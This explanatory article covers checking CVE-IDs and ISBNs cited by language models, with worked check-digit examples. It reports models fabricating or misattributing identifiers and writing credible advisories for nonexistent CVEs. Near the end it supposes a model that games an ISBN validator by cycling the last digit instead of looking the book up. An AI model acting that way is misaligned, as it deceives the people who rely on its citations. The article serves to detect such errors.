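# Check digits, registry lookup and the validation of CVE-IDs written by language models

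## Identifiers, registries and the questions a check can answer

A CVE-ID is the public name of a disclosed software vulnerability. It consists of the letters CVE, a year and a sequence number, as in CVE-2021-44228. People who maintain software use it to find out what is wrong with a product and which version fixes it. Language models now write security reports and alerts that cite CVE-IDs, and some of those CVE-IDs are wrong, though they usually look exactly like correct ones. The question is whether software can catch these errors from the identifier alone or has to check the official list of CVE-IDs every time.

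Take an invented case. A company asks a language model to review its mail server, a product called Larkspur. The model writes that Larkspur has a flaw through which an outsider can run commands on the machine, names the flaw CVE-1900-63902 and recommends an urgent upgrade. An administrator searches for the identifier to see which versions have the problem, and finds nothing, because nobody ever assigned that number. (The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set aside the prefix CVE-1900- for examples. Read it here as an ordinary recent year.)

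The administrator still can't tell whether the whole warning is invented or the flaw is real and only the number is wrong. The flaw may also be real but never have had a number. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models fail at security work, points to "silent" fixes in open-source software, which repair real vulnerabilities that nobody ever requested a CVE-ID for. An unassigned identifier therefore shows that the citation is bad, but not whether the server is safe.

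An identifier scheme consists of a syntax, which fixes what a name looks like, and a procedure for assigning names. The registry is the authoritative list of assigned names and what each one refers to. Anyone can produce a string that obeys the syntax, and that string is format-valid even if it was never assigned. Only assignment links the string to a thing in the world. ISBNs, the numbers on books, work the same way, but unlike CVE-IDs they end in a check digit, which is computed from the other digits so that common copying errors make the number invalid.

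### The CVE programme and its records

Before 1999, each vendor and vulnerability database used its own labels, so one flaw could have a dozen names, as Rijo recounts in *CVE* (2026). David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a US non-profit corporation, proposed a common naming scheme in January 1999, and the list opened that September with 321 entries. It now has more than 300,000. MITRE still runs the programme, under contract to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The programme's purpose has stayed narrow. At a forum, the vulnerability researcher Jerry Gamblin argued that CVE exists to solve a naming problem and that a longer list is not evidence of greater danger (CVE Program, 2026).

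The list is growing quickly. Rijo cites the data firm Craci, which counted 81,927 records published in 2026 by 20 October, about 281 a day. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reports a total above 100,000 for the year by 18 November. Craci's daily rate would give about 90,000 by then, so the two counts probably used different methods. On either count, a private copy of the list is out of date within hours, and what a language model learned from text collected months earlier is already out of date.

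More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can assign CVE-IDs, each within a declared scope. Most are vendors such as Microsoft and Google, which assign IDs to flaws in their own products. Others are national computer emergency response teams, hosts of open-source code such as GitHub, or platforms that pay outsiders for finding bugs. The CNA whose scope best fits a flaw has the right of first refusal, and MITRE acts as a CNA of last resort for flaws that no other CNA covers.

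Usually, a researcher first reports a flaw to the vendor or another suitable CNA. The CNA reserves a CVE-ID, often weeks before anything is public. Once a patch or workaround exists, the CNA publishes a CVE record, which is the registry entry for that ID. Under the CVE Program's rules, it should publish the record within 24 hours of making the CVE-ID public and must do so within 72 hours. A genuine CVE-ID can therefore circulate for up to three days without a published record, which is one reason the registry has several record states.

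A published record must identify at least one product as affected or possibly affected. It must also give the type or cause of the vulnerability, a prose description in English and at least one public reference other than the record itself. A checker can compare these fields with a model's report. The rules recommend, but do not require, enough detail to tell the flaw apart from similar ones. Some records bundle several distinct vulnerabilities under one CVE-ID, contrary to the basic idea of one name for one flaw. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September, the programme's board discussed such records and asked for a rule change that would turn the relevant "SHOULD" into "MUST". A checker can conclude less from a match between a model's description and a record that covers several flaws.

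Many tools also use the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. The NVD republishes CVE records, typically within an hour according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, and adds severity scores, weakness categories and machine-readable product names. NIST used to aim to analyse every record, but gave this up in April 2026 after submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software it classes as critical. Other flaws still appear in the NVD, but without the added data. A missing severity score therefore doesn't suggest that a CVE-ID is fake, and many genuine records will lack the product names that some checkers rely on.

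### Four questions

About any CVE-ID in a model's report one can ask four things, and each needs different evidence.

1. Is the string well formed? The written syntax settles this. A few lines of code can do it with no network connection.

2. Has a CNA assigned it? Only the registry has the answer. A lookup that goes no further than this is an existence check.

3. Does it belong to the flaw that the text describes? Here someone, or some program, has to fetch the record and compare its product, versions and description with the report. This is a record match, and it takes some judgement, because two honest descriptions of one flaw rarely use the same words.

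4. Is the record itself true? Reading the registry more carefully is no help, since the record is the thing in doubt. The evidence has to come from outside: the product's source code, its maker, or an attempt to reproduce the flaw.

Each check on the list takes more work than the one before. If an ID fails one, there is normally no point in running the rest, but passing one doesn't guarantee that it will pass the next. People are most likely to confuse assignment with reference. Someone who searches for a CVE-ID and stops when a page comes up has checked only that the ID exists, but may well believe they have checked the citation.

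A CVE-ID can be published in the registry even if the flaw it describes does not exist. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA should have "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability before assigning a number, but if it cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should err on the side of assignment so that people can discuss the issue under a common name. This is sensible for a naming system, but some CVE-IDs will turn out to refer to no vulnerability. The rules therefore let a CNA reject a record after publication, for instance because no vulnerability exists or because the CNA used the wrong CVE-ID.

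### Kinds of wrong identifier

In the Larkspur example, suppose the mail server does have a flaw like the one the model described, and its maker has published that flaw as CVE-1900-20417.

A miscopied identifier is an altered version of a correct one. For example, a model may have the vendor's advisory in its input but write CVE-1900-20471, with two digits swapped. A patient reader could work back to the correct identifier.

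CVE-1900-63902, from the opening case, is an unassigned identifier. It has no original to recover, and a search for it comes back empty.

Suppose the model instead writes CVE-1900-31188, which a CNA assigned to a flaw in a photo-gallery plug-in unrelated to mail. This is a misattributed identifier, and it can do more harm than an unassigned one because the search succeeds. An administrator who reads the plug-in's record may conclude that the company is unaffected, since it runs no photo gallery, and leave the mail server as it is.

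Finally, the model cites CVE-1900-20950 for a memory error in Larkspur's attachment handler. The registry has a record under that number, and it describes that error in that component. But Larkspur has never had an attachment handler, so the model has accurately cited a false record. Such records do get published. In 2026 the security firm JFrog examined a batch of new CVE records for the database engine SQLite, and reported in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* that several were based on advisories citing nonexistent functions or lines of code.

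These kinds overlap a little, because "miscopied" describes how an identifier went wrong, while "unassigned" and "misattributed" describe what it refers to, if anything. A miscopied identifier such as CVE-1900-20471 is therefore also either unassigned or misattributed. A fabricated identifier, one that a model produced without any source, may likewise be unassigned or happen to match an assigned one.

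| Kind of wrong identifier | Well formed? | Assigned? | Belongs to the flaw described? | Record true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscopied | Usually passes | Fails if the altered number is unassigned | Fails if the altered number belongs to another flaw | No help |
| Unassigned | Passes | Fails | No record to compare | No record to test |
| Misattributed | Passes | Passes | Fails | No help; the record may be perfectly true |
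| Correctly cited, false record | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The format check here catches only errors that break the syntax, such as a letter l typed for the digit 1.

The entry for a miscopied number under record match is also optimistic. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, fixed two serious flaws, which Rijo lists as CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. Miscopying the last digit can turn one into the other. Both records concern PHP, so a program that compares only product names would accept the wrong one.

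### Why models get the form right and the reference wrong

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens (a word, part of a word, or a few digits). At each step it computes how likely each possible next token is, given everything written so far, and selects one of the likely ones. When a needed fact is missing, Ding and colleagues explain, the model fills the gap with a statistically plausible continuation, without any verification step. Every CVE-ID in the training text follows the same pattern of prefix, year, hyphen and digits, so a model can easily reproduce the form. But the number 44228 has no inherent connection to Log4j, the logging library whose flaw it identifies, so a model can't work out that pairing by reasoning. It must either have retained the pairing from training or copy it from a document in its input. Thousands of pages repeat the Log4j pairing, while a minor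 flaw in a little-used plug-in may appear on only a handful, and a flaw published after training on none. The model can produce an equally plausible string of digits in all three cases.

In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) used a script to make up 100 well-formed CVE-IDs, none of them in the NVD, and asked ChatGPT for details of each. For 97 of them it produced an advisory that looked credible to the study's one evaluator, and when asked whether the identifiers were real, it flagged none. The study dates from June 2025, so it is weak evidence of how often the best current models make this mistake, but it shows that a model can write a complete and orderly advisory for an identifier that refers to no known vulnerability.

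Wrong CVE-IDs have also appeared in public. In September 2025 Jericho, a blogger and long-standing critic of the CVE programme, complained about automated vulnerability feeds in a post on jericho.blog, *Leave AI Slop out of CVE; Humans Make Mistakes Just Fine*. Jericho had repeatedly corrected Transilience, a company that advertises autonomous AI agents for cyber defence, for posting invented CVE-IDs on Twitter, and found the same fault in Fletch AI, which the security company F5 had bought. In the worst case, UNDERCODE NEWS, an account which advertises AI-powered "fact checking", announced a remote code execution flaw in Apache HTTP Server, which large companies everywhere use, and gave it a bogus CVE-ID. Another account, Trending Tech News, posted an incorrect CVE-ID and tagged the wrong vendor, Cisco.

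This is one annoyed expert's experience of one social network, with no error count or rate. Jericho calls the Apache identifier "bogus" but doesn't say whether it was unassigned or belonged to some other flaw, which would call for different checks. Still, the examples come from services that sell or advertise accuracy, and Jericho reports that nobody at those services replied to corrections and that other readers hardly seemed to notice. He also concedes that people make plenty of mistakes with CVE numbers on their own.

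By July 2026, errors in vulnerability reports had become harder to spot by eye. Participants in the CVE Program's forum still listed hallucinations among their problems, but several said that obvious machine-written rubbish was disappearing and that incorrect reports now often look professional. The notes include no figure for wrong CVE-IDs specifically.

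## How check digits work and which errors they detect

Some identifier schemes leave most possible numbers unused so that a computer can spot many wrong numbers without looking anything up. If all 1,000 three-digit codes are valid, every slip turns one valid code into another. But if a public rule makes only 100 of them valid, chosen so that no common slip turns one into another, then any common slip produces a code that breaks the rule.

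The usual way to make errors in a number detectable is to add a check digit to the end. Anyone who knows the rule can recompute the digit and see whether it matches. The digit is redundant because it adds no information about what the number identifies. Verhoeff (1969), in *Error Detecting Decimal Codes*, measured redundancy as 1 − |C|/|U|, where U is the set of all strings someone could write and C is the set the rule accepts. With one decimal check digit, the rule accepts a tenth of all strings, so the redundancy is 90%.

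Jacobus Verhoeff, a Dutch mathematician, distinguished three possible results of an error: the altered number may belong to something else, it may obey the rule but belong to nothing, or it may break the rule. A program can detect the error without knowing which numbers are in use only if the altered number breaks the rule. If the number obeys the rule but belongs to nothing, the program needs the registry to detect the error. If the number belongs to something else, the error can be detected only from context, as in Verhoeff's example of a grandmother drafted into the commandos.

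### The errors people make

Designing a good rule requires knowing which errors are common. Verhoeff obtained records of real errors from two Dutch clearing houses, which process payments between bank accounts. His main sample had 22,733 pairs, each consisting of a correct account number and what somebody had written instead. In 12,112 pairs, both numbers had six digits, and the errors in these pairs break down as follows.

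| Error | Pattern | Example | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digit | a → b | 7 → 1 | 9,574 | 79.0% |
| Adjacent transposition | ab → ba | 34 → 43 | 1,237 | 10.2% |
| Jump transposition | abc → cba | 132 → 231 | 99 | 0.8% |
| Twin | aa → bb | 11 → 22 | 67 | 0.6% |
| Phonetic | 1a → a0, or the reverse | 13 → 30 | 59 | 0.5% |
| Jump twin | aba → cbc | 131 → 232 | 35 | 0.3% |
| Other errors in two digits | | | 373 | 3.1% |
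| Errors in three or more digits | | | 668 | 5.5% |

The first two rows make up almost nine-tenths of the total, so designers judge a scheme mainly on those. The rarer types have plausible causes. Someone who misreads a 1 as a 7 will probably misread a 1 beside it the same way, and "thirteen" sounds like "thirty" in English, Dutch and German. Single-digit errors were most common in the last position, perhaps because people writing from left to right have to remember the last digit longest.

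The exact percentages come from Dutch clerks of the 1960s and would differ elsewhere. Across the samples Verhoeff knew of, single-digit errors made up 60% to 95% of errors. The table also leaves out dropped and added digits, and 5,342 pairs in the full sample had numbers of unequal length. Counting the digits catches these errors in a scheme where every number has the same length.

Verhoeff expected that no check digit would detect a wrong number that had been copied correctly, for instance from the neighbouring line of a code book, because that number is valid for something else and so satisfies the rule. He had no figure for how often this happens, though he considered that frequency more important than the frequency of random errors.

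### ISBN-10 and ISBN-13

Until 2007 a book's ISBN had ten characters. The rule multiplies the first digit by 10, the second by 9 and so on down to 1, and requires the sum of the products to be a multiple of 11:

10d₁ + 9d₂ + 8d₃ + … + 2d₉ + d₁₀ ≡ 0 (mod 11)

The notation "≡ 0 (mod 11)" means that division by 11 leaves no remainder. For 0-306-40615-2 the calculation is:

| Digit | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
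|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 27 | 0 | 42 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

The products add up to 132, which is 12 × 11, so the number is valid. The products for the first nine digits add up to 130, so the publisher adds a check digit of 2 to reach a multiple of 11. When the missing amount is 10, which no single digit can express, the ISBN ends in X. In *Checksums and error control*, a set of university course notes, Fenwick (2006) works through one such number, 0 7112 0232 X, whose total is 121.

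ISBN-10 catches every single-digit error and every swap of two different digits, even if they are far apart, because 11 is prime. A wrong digit changes the sum by its weight times the size of the mistake. Both factors lie between 1 and 10, so their product is never a multiple of 11. Swapping two digits changes the sum by the difference between their weights times the difference between the digits, and the same argument applies. ISBN-10 misses a twin error under the weights 6 and 5, because these add up to 11, and some phonetic errors.

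Some designers of modulo 11 schemes disliked using X for a check value of 10 and wrote 0 instead. With this change, the check no longer catches every single-digit error. Verhoeff tested it on his 12,112 errors, using steadily rising weights like those of the ISBN, and it missed 175 single-digit errors. The same rule with a separate eleventh symbol missed none.

The current ISBN has 13 digits and doubles as the product number in the bar code on the back cover. It also uses the bar code's check, which the International ISBN Agency's *ISBN International Users Manual* sets out. The weights alternate between 1 and 3, and the total must be a multiple of 10:

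d₁ + 3d₂ + d₃ + 3d₄ + … + 3d₁₂ + d₁₃ ≡ 0 (mod 10)

The same book's ISBN-13 is 978-0-306-40615-7:

| Digit | 9 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 9 | 21 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 1 | 15 | 7 |

The first twelve products add up to 93, and the check digit 7 brings the total to 100. The check digit differs from the old one because ISBN-13 uses a different rule, so converting an ISBN-10 to an ISBN-13 requires recalculating the check digit as well as putting 978 in front.

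ISBN-13 still catches every single-digit error, since neither 1 nor 3 shares a factor with 10, but it misses some swaps of adjacent digits. Suppose a typist swaps the 6 and 1 in 978-0-306-40615-7 and writes 978-0-306-40165-7. The two digits contributed 3 × 6 + 1 = 19 to the total before the swap and contribute 3 × 1 + 6 = 9 after it. The total falls from 100 to 90, which is still a multiple of 10, so the wrong number passes. The same swap in the ISBN-10 gives 0-306-40165-2, with a total of 127. The ISBN-10 check catches this error because 127 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11.

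Swapping adjacent digits a and b changes the ISBN-13 total by 2(a − b). If the digits differ by 5, the change is a multiple of 10 and the check misses the swap. This happens for five of the 45 possible pairs (0 and 5, 1 and 6, 2 and 7, 3 and 8, and 4 and 9), so the check misses one adjacent swap in nine if all pairs are equally common. It also misses every jump transposition, a swap of digits two places apart, because those digits have the same weight. In Verhoeff's test on his 12,112 errors, alternating weights of 3 and 1 missed 400, while rising weights modulo 11 missed 97. The book trade accepted a somewhat worse check so that its numbers would fit the worldwide bar-code system.

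### The Luhn rule

Nearly all credit card numbers end in a check digit that follows a rule by Hans P. Luhn of IBM. His patent, *Computer for verifying numbers*, on Google Patents, dates from 1954 and describes a hand-held device with belts that the user moved with a stylus. The procedure is simple enough for pencil and paper:

1. Write down the number without its check digit. Starting with the rightmost digit and moving left, double every second digit, including the rightmost.
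2. Where doubling gives two digits, add them together, so that 8 becomes 16 and then 7.
3. Add up all the results, including the digits left undoubled.
4. Choose the check digit that brings the total to a multiple of 10.

Luhn's own example is the part number 4872148:

| Digit | 4 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Contribution | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

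The total is 36, so the check digit is 4 and the full number is 48721484. Cards, Canadian social insurance numbers and mobile phone serial numbers all use the rule, and it was once proposed for CVE-IDs.

What the rule catches depends on how much each digit adds to the total:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoubled | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
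| Doubled | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Each row contains ten different values, so replacing one digit always changes the last digit of the total, and the check catches every single-digit error. But 0 adds 0 and 9 adds 9 in either kind of position, so changing 09 to 90, or 90 to 09, leaves the total unchanged. The check catches all other swaps of two different adjacent digits, which make up 88 of the 90 cases, or 97.8%, according to the University of New Brunswick's *Secrets of the LUHN-10 Algorithm*.

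Adding the two rows for a repeated digit shows which twin errors the rule misses. It cannot distinguish 22 from 55 (both contribute 6), 33 from 66 (both contribute 9) or 44 from 77 (both contribute 12). It also misses every jump transposition, for the same reason as ISBN-13.

A website can run the Luhn check before it contacts any bank. According to Scientific American, a card number that fails is certainly invalid, but passing doesn't guarantee that a number is valid. Shops therefore check passing numbers with the card company, which has the list of accounts.

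### Verhoeff's and Damm's methods

Luhn's rule misses one swap of neighbouring digits, and no rule of its type can miss fewer. Such a rule replaces each digit using a fixed table for its position and adds the results modulo 10. Let f and g be the tables for two neighbouring positions. Each table must use all ten digits to catch every single-digit error. Swapping a and b then goes undetected exactly when f(a) − g(a) and f(b) − g(b) are equal modulo 10. To catch every swap, the ten differences f(0) − g(0), …, f(9) − g(9) would all have to be different modulo 10, so they would add up to 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45, which is 5 modulo 10. But the values of f add up to 45, as do those of g, so the differences must add up to 0. At least one of the 45 pairs of different digits can therefore always be swapped undetected.

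Some authors took arguments of this sort as proof that no single decimal check digit could catch every single-digit error and every adjacent transposition. Verhoeff showed that the obstacle lay in the addition. In ordinary addition 3 + 6 equals 6 + 3, and any sensitivity to order has to come from the weights or tables. He replaced it with the symmetries of a regular pentagon, where order matters from the start: rotating the figure and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it first and then rotating it. The pentagon has ten symmetries, one for each digit. The digits 0 to 4 stand for rotations and 5 to 9 for reflections. Two digits j and k combine into j ∗ k as follows:

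| j | k | j ∗ k |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0–4 | (j + k) mod 5 |
| 0–4 | 5–9 | 5 + ((j + k) mod 5) |
| 5–9 | 0–4 | 5 + ((j − k) mod 5) |
| 5–9 | 5–9 | (j − k) mod 5 |

So 1 ∗ 5 is 6, while 5 ∗ 1 is 9. But two rotations give the same result in either order, and the bare method misses a third of adjacent swaps, so Verhoeff added a substitution that turns the digits 0123456789 into 1576283094. The check digit stays as it is, the digit to its left goes through the substitution once, the next digit twice, and so on. The number is valid if the results, combined from right to left, give 0.

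In 2363, the last 3 is the check digit. The 6 becomes 3, the other 3 becomes 6 and then 3 again, and the 2 becomes 7, then 0, then 1. Combining the values gives 3 ∗ 3 = 1, then 1 ∗ 3 = 4, then 4 ∗ 1 = 0. The number passes because the final result is 0. If someone swaps the middle digits and writes 2633, the values to combine are 3, 6, 6 and 1. These give 3 ∗ 6 = 9, then 9 ∗ 6 = 3, then 3 ∗ 1 = 4, so the check fails.

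The method catches every single-digit error because each step is reversible, so changing one digit always changes the final result. Verhoeff chose the substitution so that swapping two different adjacent digits always changes the result too. With this substitution, the method also detects about 95% of twin, jump and phonetic errors, if all errors of a given type are equally likely.

In 2004 H. Michael Damm, then a doctoral student at Marburg, reached the same two guarantees with a single table and no separate substitutions. The table has ten rows and ten columns, numbered 0 to 9, with one digit in each cell. Start with 0 and read the number from left to right. At each step the current value selects the row, the next digit selects the column, and the entry there becomes the new value. With one suitable table, 572 goes through these steps:

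| Current value (row) | Next digit (column) | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 |

The last value, 4, is the check digit, so the full number is 5724. Processing that 4 as well leads to row 4, column 4, which holds 0. Every entry on the table's diagonal is 0, so processing a valid number always ends at 0.

Every row and column of Damm's table contains each digit once, so a wrong digit produces a wrong value, which stays wrong if the remaining digits are correct. To detect swaps of adjacent digits, Damm needed a table in which processing x and then y gives a different value from processing y and then x, for any starting value and any two different digits x and y. For 7524, the values are 6, 2, 0 and 5, and the check fails.

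No practical scheme with a single check digit detects much more than this. Verhoeff found three-digit codes that also catch all twin errors, but they have only two information digits and one check digit. A four-digit version would have to contain ten such codes, one for each possible leading digit, with no number in common. According to Dunning (2025), in *A Permutation-Free Length 3 Decimal Check Digit Code*, apparently not even two such codes with no number in common are known.

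Mathematically better schemes are also harder to maintain. Fenwick reports that Wagner and Putter, who designed check digits for a commercial customer, advised against the pentagon method where less skilled programmers might have to maintain the code. The customer had room for four check digits, so they combined a modulo 11, a modulo 97 and a Luhn-type check, because ordinary staff could understand each one.

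### The modulo 97 check in bank account numbers

A scheme with two check digits can leave far more numbers unused. The International Bank Account Number (IBAN) consists of a two-letter country code, two check digits and the national account number. Its check comes from ISO/IEC 7064, an international standard for check characters. According to the manual page for Debian's Perl module *CheckDigits::M97_002*, the check digits are generated by moving the country code and check digits to the end, setting the check digits to 00, replacing each letter with a number (A is 10, B is 11, and so on up to 35 for Z), dividing by 97 and subtracting the remainder from 98.

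In the specimen IBAN GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32, the check digits are 82. To calculate them, a program moves the first four characters to the end, sets the check digits to 00 and replaces the letters with numbers, which gives 3214282912345698765432161100. Dividing this by 97 leaves a remainder of 16, and 98 − 16 = 82. To verify an IBAN, a program converts it in the same way but keeps the existing check digits. The remainder must then be 1.

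The number 97 is prime and close to the largest two-digit number. The check catches every single wrong digit and every swap of two digits, however far apart they are in an IBAN, because neither error can change the total by a multiple of 97. It also catches all twin, jump twin and phonetic errors in the digits. An error that affects only two neighbouring digits goes undetected only if it replaces 00 with 97, 01 with 98 or 02 with 99, or the reverse. Errors spread over more digits go undetected about one time in 97.

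A bank can run this test on a customer's form before it sends any money, which Swift, the bank messaging network, lists among the advantages of the IBAN. The two digits after the country code don't always add protection, though. In Portugal they are always 50, according to Banco de Portugal's *International Bank Account Number*. This is possible only if every Portuguese account number leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 97, so in effect the national number already carries its own modulo 97 check.

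### The schemes compared

One pair of numbers appeared 89 times in Verhoeff's sample, so he removed the duplicates and ran a second test on the 2,136 errors that affected more than one digit. Alternating weights of 3 and 1, as in ISBN-13, missed 288 of them, Luhn's rule missed 201, the pentagon method with the substitution above missed 104, and rising weights modulo 11 missed 92. The sample is too small to rank the last two methods, but it is large enough to show that both miss fewer of these errors than the first two.

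These differences disappear if the number on the page has no relation to any correct number. The chance of passing is then the share of strings that the rule accepts. As Verhoeff put it, all redundancy helps against random errors, but among codes with equal redundancy no design does better than another. A random string passes Damm's check as often as Luhn's, one time in ten. According to the summary by IEC (2003), the scope of the standard behind the IBAN check excludes systems designed to detect deliberate falsification. The rules are public, so anyone can calculate a valid check digit for any number.

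| Scheme | Always caught | Missed | Random strings that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISBN-10 | Single-digit errors; swaps of any two digits | Twin errors under weights 6 and 5; some phonetic errors | 1/11 |
| ISBN-13 | Single-digit errors; phonetic errors | Adjacent swaps and twin errors where the digits differ by 5; all jump transpositions | 1/10 |
| Luhn | Single-digit errors; adjacent swaps except 09 with 90 | 09 with 90; 22 with 55, 33 with 66, 44 with 77; all jump transpositions | 1/10 |
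| Verhoeff | Single-digit errors; adjacent swaps | About 5% of twin, jump and phonetic errors | 1/10 |
| Damm | Single-digit errors; adjacent swaps | Some twin and jump errors | 1/10 |
| Modulo 97 (IBAN) | Single-digit errors; swaps of any two digits; twin, jump twin and phonetic errors | 00 with 97, 01 with 98, 02 with 99; about 1 in 97 larger errors | About 1/97 |

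## Check digits against invented numbers

Check digits were designed to catch mistakes by tired clerks. The rules are public, so anyone can use them to invent a number that passes. But a check digit still catches most invented numbers if the inventor doesn't know the rule or doesn't apply it, which may well be true of a language model making up a plausible ISBN.

If a generator ignores the rule for a single decimal check digit, its numbers fail the check 90% of the time. A list of invented numbers is easier to catch than a single one. If a text cites five invented ISBNs, each independent of the others, at least one fails with probability 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%.

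That figure assumes that the generator picks digits at random. A model's training data contains many real ISBNs, so some of the wrong ones it writes will be real ISBNs of other books, which pass. If half of the wrong ISBNs belong to other books and the rest are random, a wrong ISBN passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%. If the generator calculates the check digit correctly, every ISBN it writes will pass.

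| Where the wrong ISBNs come from | Chance that one passes | Chance that all five pass |
|---|---|---|
| Digits chosen without regard to the rule | 10% | 0.001% |
| Half are real ISBNs of other books | 55% | 5% |
| Nine in ten are real ISBNs of other books | 91% | 62% |
| The generator calculates the check digit | 100% | 100% |

The entries in a real list won't be independent either. A model that works out the check digit for one reference will probably do so for the whole list. If one in five lists of invented ISBNs comes from such a model, about a fifth of all invented lists will pass completely, whether they have five entries or fifty.

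### A hunt for typing errors on Wikipedia

In *AI-generated content in Wikipedia*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress on 27 December 2025, Mathias Schindler described a project that "accidentally built a ChatGPT detector". Schindler had set out to write a tool to find and repair broken ISBNs in Wikipedia, and expected mostly typing errors. The tool also found passages written by language models, because the models often got the check digit wrong.

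Schindler then contacted the editors who had added this text without saying where it came from. Many had meant well; they wanted to fill a gap in an article and didn't know that a chatbot might make up the book it cited.

The case shows that a simple checksum can lead a human reader to invented references. It can't show how many such references exist, because the tool could not flag an article whose invented ISBNs all passed. Schindler's "often", which he qualified with "for now", doesn't give a rate either.

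A failed check also doesn't show whether a person or a model made the mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the ISBNs people type contain an error that the check catches, and that 1% of the ISBNs in an encyclopedia come from a model that ignores the rule. Out of 10,000 ISBNs, people typed 9,900, of which 99 fail, and the model invented 100, of which 90 fail. An editor who blamed a model for a given failure would be right only about half the time.

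Several failures in one article are much stronger evidence. On the same assumptions, about one human-written list of five ISBNs in 100,000 would contain exactly three failures, whereas 99% of lists of five invented ISBNs would contain three or more. The difference is smaller in practice because people can copy several errors from one bad catalogue.

An ISBN can fail the check even when the citation copies it correctly. Some publishers who didn't know about check digits numbered a new book by adding one to the previous book's ISBN, and printed the result on the cover. Many library systems let a cataloguer confirm that such a number belongs to the book even though it fails the check. Software that deleted every failing ISBN would therefore delete some that were cited correctly.

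Signs of AI writing, a guide that Wikipedia volunteers maintain, treats an invalid checksum as a very likely sign that an ISBN is incorrect, but only as a possible sign that a model invented the reference. Wikipedia's citation templates, the forms that editors fill in to produce a reference, display a warning when the checksum fails. For links that look fabricated, the guide suggests asking the editor what happened, since someone who can supply the right link and explain the mistake probably made a human error. The same question would work for an ISBN.

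One draft article quoted in the guide, from May 2025, cites a book with the ISBN 979-8-987654321-0. A program can reject this ISBN without the checksum because it has 14 digits instead of 13. Nine of the digits also count down from 9 to 1.

The guide's examples of invented DOIs are closer to the CVE problem. A DOI is a permanent identifier for a scholarly article or similar object, and the scheme has no general check digit. ChatGPT supported a passage on Ohm's law with two articles from *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, and gave a DOI for each. Both articles were invented, and both DOIs led to something else. The supposed author of one article, dated 1967, had by then been dead for more than 30 years. An editor could discover the false citations only by following the links and comparing the pages they led to with the citations.

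### When a model gets the check digit right

The last digit of an ISBN is harder for a model to predict than the first few. Every ISBN-13 starts with 978 or 979, and the next digits depend on the country or language and the publisher, so a model can learn these patterns from its training text. The check digit has no such pattern, because changing any one of the twelve digits before it changes the check digit too. A model can get it right reliably only by reproducing a memorized ISBN, copying the ISBN from a document or calculating the digit.

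A language model can correctly reproduce the ISBN of a well-known book. Wikipedia's guide quotes another ChatGPT passage on Ohm's law, which cites the eighth edition of Dorf and Svoboda's *Introduction to Electric Circuits* with the ISBN 9780470521571. The weighted total is 110, a multiple of 10, so the number passes the check. The guide faults the citation for having no page number, which makes it useless for checking the claim. For an obscure book, the model may reproduce the title and publisher but only part of the ISBN, and fill in the rest.

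The calculation takes twelve multiplications by 1 or 3 and then one addition, which is trivial for a current model that writes out its working. A model that can run code needs only a line or two, and Schindler had Claude, Anthropic's model, write the ISBN checker. The wrong digits on Wikipedia are therefore better explained by models skipping the calculation than by an inability to do it. A model writing a bibliography has no particular reason to do arithmetic on a number that already looks right.

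A language model is more likely to produce valid check digits if invalid ones are rejected. Suppose a publishing tool rejects any reference with an invalid ISBN and asks the model to try again. The model should look the book up, but it could instead just change the last digit. There are only ten possibilities, so it would succeed within nine further attempts even if it couldn't calculate the right one. The tool would then accept references to books that may not exist. A person who sees Wikipedia's warning about an invalid ISBN can do the same thing. A checksum is therefore more useful for deciding which references to look up than for deciding which to publish.

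Chatbots that search the web also weaken the test, because they can copy an ISBN, including its check digit, from a library or bookseller. The October 2026 version of Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing notes that web search has made citations fairly common in machine-written text, though they aren't necessarily accurate. Its list of the most common current signs includes stray formatting codes and long-winded edit summaries, but not bad ISBNs. This is only weak evidence that models now get the digit right. Most articles cite few books, so bad ISBNs can be rare and still be a useful sign when they appear.

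### Invented card numbers

People were deliberately inventing numbers long before language models. In *Credit card numbers checksums and hashes, the story of a scamming attempt*, on the blog of the password manager 1Password, Goldberg (2012) describes a recorded phone call that said a Bank of America debit card beginning with 4217 needed "revalidating". Goldberg had no such card, but wanted to make up a number to see what the callers would ask for next.

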